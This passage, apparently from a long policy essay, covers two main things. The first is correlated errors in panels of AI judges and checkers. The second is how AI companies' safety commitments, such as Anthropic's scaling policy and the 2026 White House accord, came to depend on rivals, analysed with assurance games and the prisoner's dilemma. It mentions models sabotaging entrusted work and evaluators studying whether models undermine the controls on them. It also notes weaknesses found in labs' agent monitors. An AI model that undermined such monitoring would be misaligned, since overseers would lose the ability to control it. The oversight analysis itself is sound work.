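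There is less evidence on training methods. Hossain and colleagues gave three small models extra training by reinforcement learning, which lowered the correlation only from 0.17 to 0.15. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that their errors were correlated too. Changing the instructions made almost no difference in the studies by Kohli and by Nogueira and colleagues, and asking Kohli's judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar. None of these studies compared models trained on entirely separate data, which would be the most direct test of that remedy.

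Combining strong and weak models gave the largest increase in independence. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on the same 400 cases:

| Panel | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
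| The six strong models together | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six strong and five small models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the small models to the six strong ones doubled the panel's effective number of independent judges and made its verdicts slightly more accurate. But the three most similar judges did best, because they individually made the fewest mistakes. On a second set of cases, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel scored highest, with 71.3% compared with 68.0% for those three. Adding more independent judges therefore helps only if they aren't too much less accurate.

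A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they could outvote the models that were right. More elaborate ways of counting votes helped little in Kohli's tests, where the best reliable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and a panel of independent models.

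A human member may add more independence than another model. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the same questions, though the comparison favours people because the right answer was the one most people had given. Human reviewers also miss a lot, and their catch rate in the programming study was only about 40%. But if a person with that catch rate checked everything that got past the three AI checkers with the shared blind spot, and the person's misses were unrelated to theirs, the share of undetected faults would fall from 5% to 3%. A fourth AI checker with the same blind spot would leave it at 5%. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels of people and models would be as independent as the human panels.

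Another option is to check the work against evidence from outside the panel. *JuryProbe* (2026) does this only for approvals that are likely to reflect a shared error, which saves follow-up capacity because most approvals don't need the extra check. It can catch a false claim that every model believes, as long as the evidence is sound and the system recognises the approval as risky. It helps less when the task is badly specified because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out, a panel of any size judges the work against a specification it did not write and cannot question.

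## A company's safety promise that came to depend on its rivals: Anthropic, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release more capable models until it had adequate safeguards for them, whatever other companies did. Since February 2026, it has promised to delay its models in only two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. It still limits itself in other ways.

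### From an unconditional promise to version 3.0

The first Responsible Scaling Policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help people make dangerous weapons, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

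Anthropic's promise was unconditional, but the company was counting on others to help keep it. In a post explaining version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had expected the strictest safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company to implement alone. It had hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies and that governments would see the danger by the time it needed those safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and California, New York and the European Union began to require such documents. But Anthropic found that the US federal government still mostly put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.

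Anthropic had loosened the policy several times before the rewrite. In October 2024, it kept the promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards but gave itself more freedom in how to test them. A footnote in that version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it reached the level below. In May, the same month it put ASL-3 safeguards into use, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from what ASL-3 security had to prevent, arguing that the risks at that level didn't warrant that protection.

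Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 for several reasons. The thresholds had proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The higher safety levels also looked hard to meet. Anthropic had found ASL-3 manageable, but it cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". The company considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

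Unclear tests would be a problem even for a company with no rivals, so they don't justify making a promise depend on what rivals do. The cost of the higher levels is a better reason, but only when combined with competition. Under the old policy, a company that couldn't provide the required safeguards had to stop. Anthropic removed that requirement because it no longer believed that stopping while its rivals continued would make the world safer.

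### What Anthropic promises alone

The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. For each of four dangerous capabilities, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it recommends to all frontier developers (companies that build the most capable models).

| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends to all frontier developers |
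|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new types of such weapons | Extend these protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Make the same case for well-funded teams, which probably requires much stronger security |
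| Sabotage important work that people entrust to them | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies and on how it monitors them | Make a strong case that models won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research, including AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and search all critical development work, and test its models and safeguards | Make a strong case that neither leading states nor a company's own chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

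Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations on known weapons and on sabotage. It doesn't say the same about new weapons, and it says it can't guarantee safety on its own for automated research. It therefore relies more on other companies and governments as the danger increases.

Not everything in the middle column is binding. Many of the details are in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic calls public targets rather than hard commitments. The procedural promises are firmer. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, show an unredacted copy to at least 200 employees, and pay for a yearly outside check that it has followed its main procedures. These promises don't depend on what rivals do, but a company could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

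Anthropic's decisions can also depend on its rivals through what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can't approve the Risk Report without approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission. The company must also explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and how the comparison influenced its decision.

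Marginal reasoning can be correct for each company and still leave the danger in place. Suppose five companies sell equally dangerous models and an attacker needs only one. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, but if all five withdrew their models, the attacker would have none. Anthropic partly guards against this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total risk.

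### The three competitor-contingent commitments

The promises that depend directly on rivals are in Appendix A of the policy.

| Situation | What triggers the promise | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
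| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own and would cost it no more than it cost the competitor | To make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but not necessarily to delay anything |

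The promises to delay cover two situations, one in which Anthropic has no rival close behind and one in which all its rivals have strong safety measures. Neither promise applies if even one close rival lacks those measures, however many others have them, so one careless company out of five close rivals would be enough.

Both promises require clear or strong evidence about other companies, so doubt about a rival has the same effect as a careless rival. Anthropic expects that in many cases it won't have enough information, and it will then use its best judgement. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, and nobody outside the company can declare that a promise to delay has taken effect. The trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but the reviewers only comment on it. GovAI observes that these reports rely largely on self-reporting, and the same therefore applies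 to the conditions that trigger the promises.

Anthropic also sets and revises the threshold for automated AI research, above which a model counts as highly capable. In February 2026, it described this threshold as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. It revised the definition in April and again in July. The threshold is now met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automated research and seem likely to speed progress up further. Steady progress doesn't count under the July wording, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

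By then, the threshold was close. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

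On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't appear to meet the threshold. The next day, it told the American financial regulator that the company had met it. According to Zinner, Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. It hasn't named or dated those future models, so it is unclear whether the company is "about to" have a highly capable model in the sense of Appendix A. Even if it is, neither promise to delay applies without the required evidence about its competitors.

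### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has also made its safety framework depend on its rivals, but in the opposite direction. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it could lower the safeguards it required if it confirmed that another developer had released a dangerous model without comparable protection. It could do this only if it judged that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announced the change, and stayed more protective than the other developer.

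Google DeepMind's wording was looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it argued that some safeguards do much less good unless all relevant companies adopt them. It presented these safeguards as recommendations to the industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others did the same.

Appendix A requires Anthropic to do more when its rivals are careful. OpenAI's clause lets it do less when a rival is careless, but limits the damage by requiring OpenAI to stay ahead of that rival. If every company rated 10 for safeguards and one fell to 4, others with the same clause could fall to 5 but no further. Their reductions wouldn't justify more, because every company that had reacted would still be above 4. One defection could therefore lower standards across the industry without setting off repeated rounds of cuts. If the careless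 company fell again, however, the others would have a reason to lower their standards further.

### The assurance game

In what game theorists call an assurance game, or stag hunt, people want to cooperate only if others will too. The second name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. Suppose two AI companies each choose between restraint and racing. The table shows what one of them gets.

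| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If both companies restrain, one that switches to racing lowers its payoff from 4 to 3. If both race, one that switches to restraint lowers its payoff from 2 to 0. Both outcomes are therefore stable, as in the Diamond–Dybvig bank, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

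Let p be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint then pays 4p on average, and racing pays 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is at least as good if

4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2/3.

A company that gives its rival an even chance of restraining will race, although both would be better off if neither did.

More rivals make restraint harder. Suppose a company has five rivals, and its payoff from restraint falls to 0 if any of them races. Restraint is then at least as good a choice as racing only if the chance that all five rivals restrain is at least two thirds. If they decide independently, each must be about 92% likely to restrain, since 0.92⁵ ≈ 0.66. If each is 80% likely to restrain, all five will do so only 33% of the time, and the company's average payoff would be 1.31 from restraint and 2.33 from racing.

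If the five always act alike, for example because one law binds them all, a two-thirds chance is enough again. Correlation made panels of AI checkers less useful, but here it helps, as long as what the companies have in common leads them to show restraint. But if all the companies have made promises like Anthropic's, a single careless newcomer releases them all from those promises at once.

How much a company loses by restraining alone matters as much as the number of rivals. If lone restraint were worth 1.5 instead of 0, a company with one rival would need only a one-in-three chance that the rival restrains. With five independent rivals, each would have to be about 80% likely to restrain, instead of 92%. If lone restraint were worth 2 or more, rivals' behaviour wouldn't matter. This fits Anthropic's experience with ASL-3, which it introduced alone because it could bear the loss, and it suggests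 that making a safeguard less burdensome can encourage restraint as much as a promise can.

### When the game is a prisoner's dilemma

Now suppose that racing against a restrained rival pays 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner takes most of the market. Racing is then better if the rival restrains (5 against 4) and also if the rival races (2 against 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint would pay only if

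4p ≥ 5p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2,

which is impossible, because a probability can't exceed 1. Even a company that was certain of its rival's restraint would race. Both would end up with 2, although they could have had 4 each.

The value of a conditional promise depends on the companies' incentives. In an assurance game, a company that sees its rival hold back serves its own interest by keeping its promise. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same company would gain by breaking it, so the promise works only if something removes that gain, such as a law, a binding contract or the threat of losing staff and customers.

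Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) has the more pessimistic of the two games in its headline. Anthropic's statements fit both games. Its promise to match careful competitors makes most sense in an assurance game, but it has also described the temptation in the prisoner's dilemma. According to Quartz (2026), it said in June 2026 that the incentive to defect quietly from a joint pause was "enormous", because a company that continued could take the lead.

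Nobody has measured these payoffs, and they can differ between companies. A company that mainly fears a catastrophe may be in an assurance game while its rival, which mainly wants market share, is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the first company understands its rival's position, it should race too. A company's view of AI risk can therefore change what its competitors do, even if it doesn't change how they view the risk.

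### Knowing whether rivals restrain

In an assurance game, checks can greatly reduce the share of companies that must restrain themselves before restraint is worthwhile. Suppose 18 of 100 companies restrain themselves, and an outside evaluator can tell with 90% accuracy whether a company does. About 16 of the restrained companies and 8 of the others will pass. Two thirds of those that pass are therefore restrained, which is just enough to make restraint worthwhile for a company with a single rival. Without the check, 67 of the 100 would have to be restrained. If a company has five independent rivals and all of them pass, the required chance that each is restrained, as estimated before the check, falls from 92% to about 57%.

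Such accuracy may be hard to achieve. Anthropic pointed out in June that companies can hide the training of a model far more easily than governments can hide missile silos. It argued that a credible pause would require well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to be able to verify that the others had stopped. Evaluators with employee-like access could help only at companies that admit them.

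What companies learn about each other also matters. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which each team gives up speed for safety and the first to finish decides the outcome. Suppose safety is the probability that the finished AI is safe, and a team that adds 0.1 of safety loses 0.1 of its lead. Two teams know that one of them is 0.2 ahead. If each sees a safe victory by the other as no better than a disaster, the leader will go no higher than a safety level of 0.2, because above that the other team could overtake it by taking no precautions.

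If each team instead values the other's safe victory half as much as its own, the leader can choose 0.4. To overtake it, the other team would have to go below 0.2, and its own victory would then be worth less than 0.2 on average. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the other team holds back. In this model, safety can therefore come from a long lead or from rivals that don't mind losing to each other. Danger also tends to rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Evaluators might avoid this by confirming a company's safeguards without revealing how far ahead it is.

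The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which all teams face the same trade-off between speed and safety. Anthropic's promise about what it would do when leading follows similar reasoning, since it would delay to work on safety only until its lead ran out. But American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026. With so small a lead, the promise would allow little extra time for safety work even if it applied.

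### Two views of the change

Anthropic defends conditional promises by arguing that a lone pause mainly changes who leads. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He prefers a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company at the front gets others to copy its practices. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have mentioned a practice, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in it.

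OpenAI and Google DeepMind had earlier adopted similar frameworks, which supports the idea that good practices can spread. But copying a document is easier than pausing and giving up a lead. The argument against pausing alone also has a weak point, because when one company stops, the next fastest takes the lead, and that company isn't necessarily the least careful. The least careful company takes the lead only if it is also the next fastest, or if several careful companies stop together while it continues.

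Critics can reply that conditional promises allow everyone to wait. Suppose six companies each promise to adopt strong safeguards once the other five have them, and none has them yet. They can all race indefinitely without breaking their word. The same promises would help keep safeguards in place if all six companies already had them, but to get there, some company has to act before its rivals do.

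Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, makes a different objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic leads others both to race and to improve their safety, and that this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can still influence others without leading the field, though less strongly. If so, a company that fell to second place would lose less than the case against pausing alone implies. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

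OpenAI drew a different conclusion from the limits of acting alone, arguing that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In the assurance game, a law can help by making rivals more likely to show restraint and by making them act together. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can also reduce the reward for racing. But a company that waits for such a law still depends on others to act, and an American law would not bind developers in other countries.

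### Restraint without a promise

Anthropic has since delayed some of its work on new models, but it doesn't attribute these delays to Appendix A. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The company is also trying out a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable.

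These steps count against the view that no company will hold back until its rivals do. They are also small enough to fit the assurance game, in which a company can hold back alone if it loses little by doing so. Amodei stressed that six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months, but it is far shorter than the open-ended stop that the 2023 policy could have required.

Voluntary restraint is harder for rivals to rely on than a promise. After version 3.0 came out, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, but it is also free not to. Other companies can see that it has waited once, which should make them somewhat more confident that it will wait again, but they can't point to a rule that requires it to. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development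 Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

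## Joint pledges by AI companies: from the 2023 White House commitments to the 2026 accord

AI companies have also made safety promises together, usually at a government's request. In an assurance game, each company needs a good reason to expect its rivals to hold back too. A joint pledge could provide that reason, but only if companies keep such pledges and their rivals can see that they do.

### The record of earlier pledges

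Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. The White House set up no way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if public documents it had released by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and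 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Some of the low scores may reflect secrecy. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some signatories also build few models of their own, so the commitment to guard weights hardly suited them. Scores could also be too high, because a company would have earned the point for describing a safeguard it didn't really operate. The scores also don't measure whether companies changed anything because of the pledge. But even secret compliance does little to reassure a rival that is deciding whether to hold back, because the rival can't rely on safeguards it doesn't know about.

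At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, another group of 16 companies, which overlapped with the first and included the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits set in those frameworks. A METR list dated February 2025 names eight companies with published frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. All eight had signed in Seoul, so at least half of the original signatories had published a framework by around the deadline. Counting frameworks is a weak test, however, because a company can later ignore or rewrite its own.

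Seven outside reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers graded nine companies for the July 2026 AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

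The reviewers used 37 indicators, based mostly on public documents and a survey. The three companies with failing grades were among the four that didn't answer the survey, so missing information may have lowered their grades. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights and leave customers to add safety controls. Several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of stricter AI safety, and a different panel might have graded less harshly. The finding about pause promises is more reliable than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

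Three of the four companies that retreated also had frameworks that took their rivals' conduct into account, so each retreat may have made the next one easier. But all four faced the same competition, and the order in which they changed their policies doesn't show whether they were responding to each other's retreats or to that shared pressure.

### Nine hours in September 2026

At 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that developers must slow the pace at which they make their models more capable. Elon Musk, who runs xAI's successor SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m. (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

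The three clearly reacted to the essay, which makes this look like a cascade towards compliance. Calling for a slowdown also carries less risk when other companies do the same. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin argues that the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. Investors add to the pressure to race, because a company preparing to go public has a lot to lose if it scares them off, and it bears that risk alone if no other company speaks up.

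All four also faced the same outside pressure. Martin points to the July attack on Hugging Face and to an Anthropic report on people who had tried to use its models for research that could help build biological weapons. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and some members of Congress were urging the Speaker to keep the House in session so that it could act. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose.

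The order of the replies counts against a pure cascade. In Granovetter's model, the most reluctant people join last. Musk had pointedly stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown, yet he spoke second, so the number of companies that had already spoken can hardly have persuaded him. Common pressure had probably made all four willing to speak, and the essay gave them an occasion to do it on the same day.

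The replies also didn't commit anyone to a particular pace, only to the view that the industry should slow down. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call would look like an attempt to get rules written in their favour or an election stunt.

### Amodei's three steps

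The essay was Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and it sets out a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access. They check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess models while they are still in training.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
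3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Altman called the idea great and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He added that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

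Limits on pace, by contrast, bind nobody. Amodei writes that some of the most useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Among possible international agreements, he writes that a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest, shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest of the three.

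The only promise that took effect in September was to let in outside evaluators. They can report that a company is moving fast, but they don't slow it down. They matter for pacing because a later agreement on pace would need someone to verify it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Apart from the signatures, the accord fits on one page. Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

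1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, both in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should make sure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
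4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements and has no penalties or enforcer, but it leaves open the possibility of turning these measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for AI safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

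Each company can put all four layers in place on its own. That makes the accord sturdier than a commitment that depends on what competitors do, because the controls remain just as useful to the other companies if one defects. But the accord is a poor basis for a slowdown, because none of the layers limits the pace of development, and the reports go to each company's own board, so a company could skip a layer for months without its rivals finding out.

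### What the companies have done since

Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. At the end of November, Amodei proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments and audits, and set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. By then Anthropic had postponed some of its own training and releases.

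OpenAI has taken smaller steps. It delayed going public because, Altman said, it still had so much safety work to do. But on the day of the accord, it launched a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. On 16 November, it named four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

There is little public evidence of what Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have done to carry out the accord. They may have complied in private or done nothing. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the 2023 commitments and recommended that companies publish a report, for instance six months after making a pledge, on what they had done about each part of it. The accord does not call for such reports.

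### Who controls what evaluators can publish

METR has six people at Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions but can remove confidential details.

The terms at OpenAI differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour.

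| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| What the company can keep out of the public report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
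| What the evaluators can disclose about these limits | Whether the company removed anything and whether their findings depended on it | How removals affect their conclusions | What access OpenAI refused and whether its restrictions affected their conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Apollo Research can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

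Several researchers think these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

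Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. The accord requires only an independent auditor or evaluator and doesn't specify employee-like access. If Mowshowitz is right, the joint pledge gave OpenAI a lower standard to fall back on. A pledge written so that six competitors can all sign it may raise standards at the least careful companies while lowering them at a company that had promised more.

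The case for inside access is still strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. METR's staff also found several new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, during shorter visits of three weeks to each company. A researcher from Redwood joined them at OpenAI.

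Evaluators lack the legal authority of the supervisors who work inside banks, to whom Amodei compares them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR is too small, that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that a few days before Amodei's essay appeared, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

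As Gyges says, METR can't make Anthropic do anything. But an evaluator without authority can still inform people who have it, such as a board or a parliament, and can tell rivals whether a company is keeping its word. How well it does this depends on what the company lets it publish.

### What rivals learn from an evaluator

On 5 November, METR published its first large study under these terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, because that evidence could help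 other developers speed up.

Liam Byrne, who chairs a House of Commons committee on business and science, asked for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December but acknowledged that the removals make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that Anthropic's reasoning added to his concern that companies put competition ahead of safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. OpenAI has accepted a similar arrangement with Transluce, whose full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

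Confidential disclosure to a trusted body avoids giving research secrets to competitors, but it leaves open what competitors should learn about each other's conduct. That depends on what they already believe. In the assurance game, a company with one rival holds back if it thinks the rival is at least two thirds likely to do the same. Suppose it puts the chance at 80%. Without an evaluator, it holds back even in the 20% of cases when the rival is secretly racing. With an evaluator who reveals the truth, it races whenever the rival does, so the chance that it holds back falls from 100% to 80%.

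Now suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will hold back. It always races without an evaluator, but with one it holds back whenever the rival does, which is half the time. Making companies' behavior visible therefore helps most where they distrust one another, and it can end restraint that relied on misplaced trust. A public report also reaches every rival at once, as SVB's announcement reached its depositors, so revealing a single defection could set off several others.

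This calculation takes the rival's conduct as fixed, but a company that expects its rivals to find out has less reason to race in the first place. Take the prisoner's dilemma, in which racing against a restrained rival pays 5, mutual restraint pays 4 and mutual racing pays 2. Suppose a company races throughout a period, stays undetected for a share h of it, and faces a racing rival for the rest. It receives on average

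5h + 2(1 − h) = 2 + 3h,

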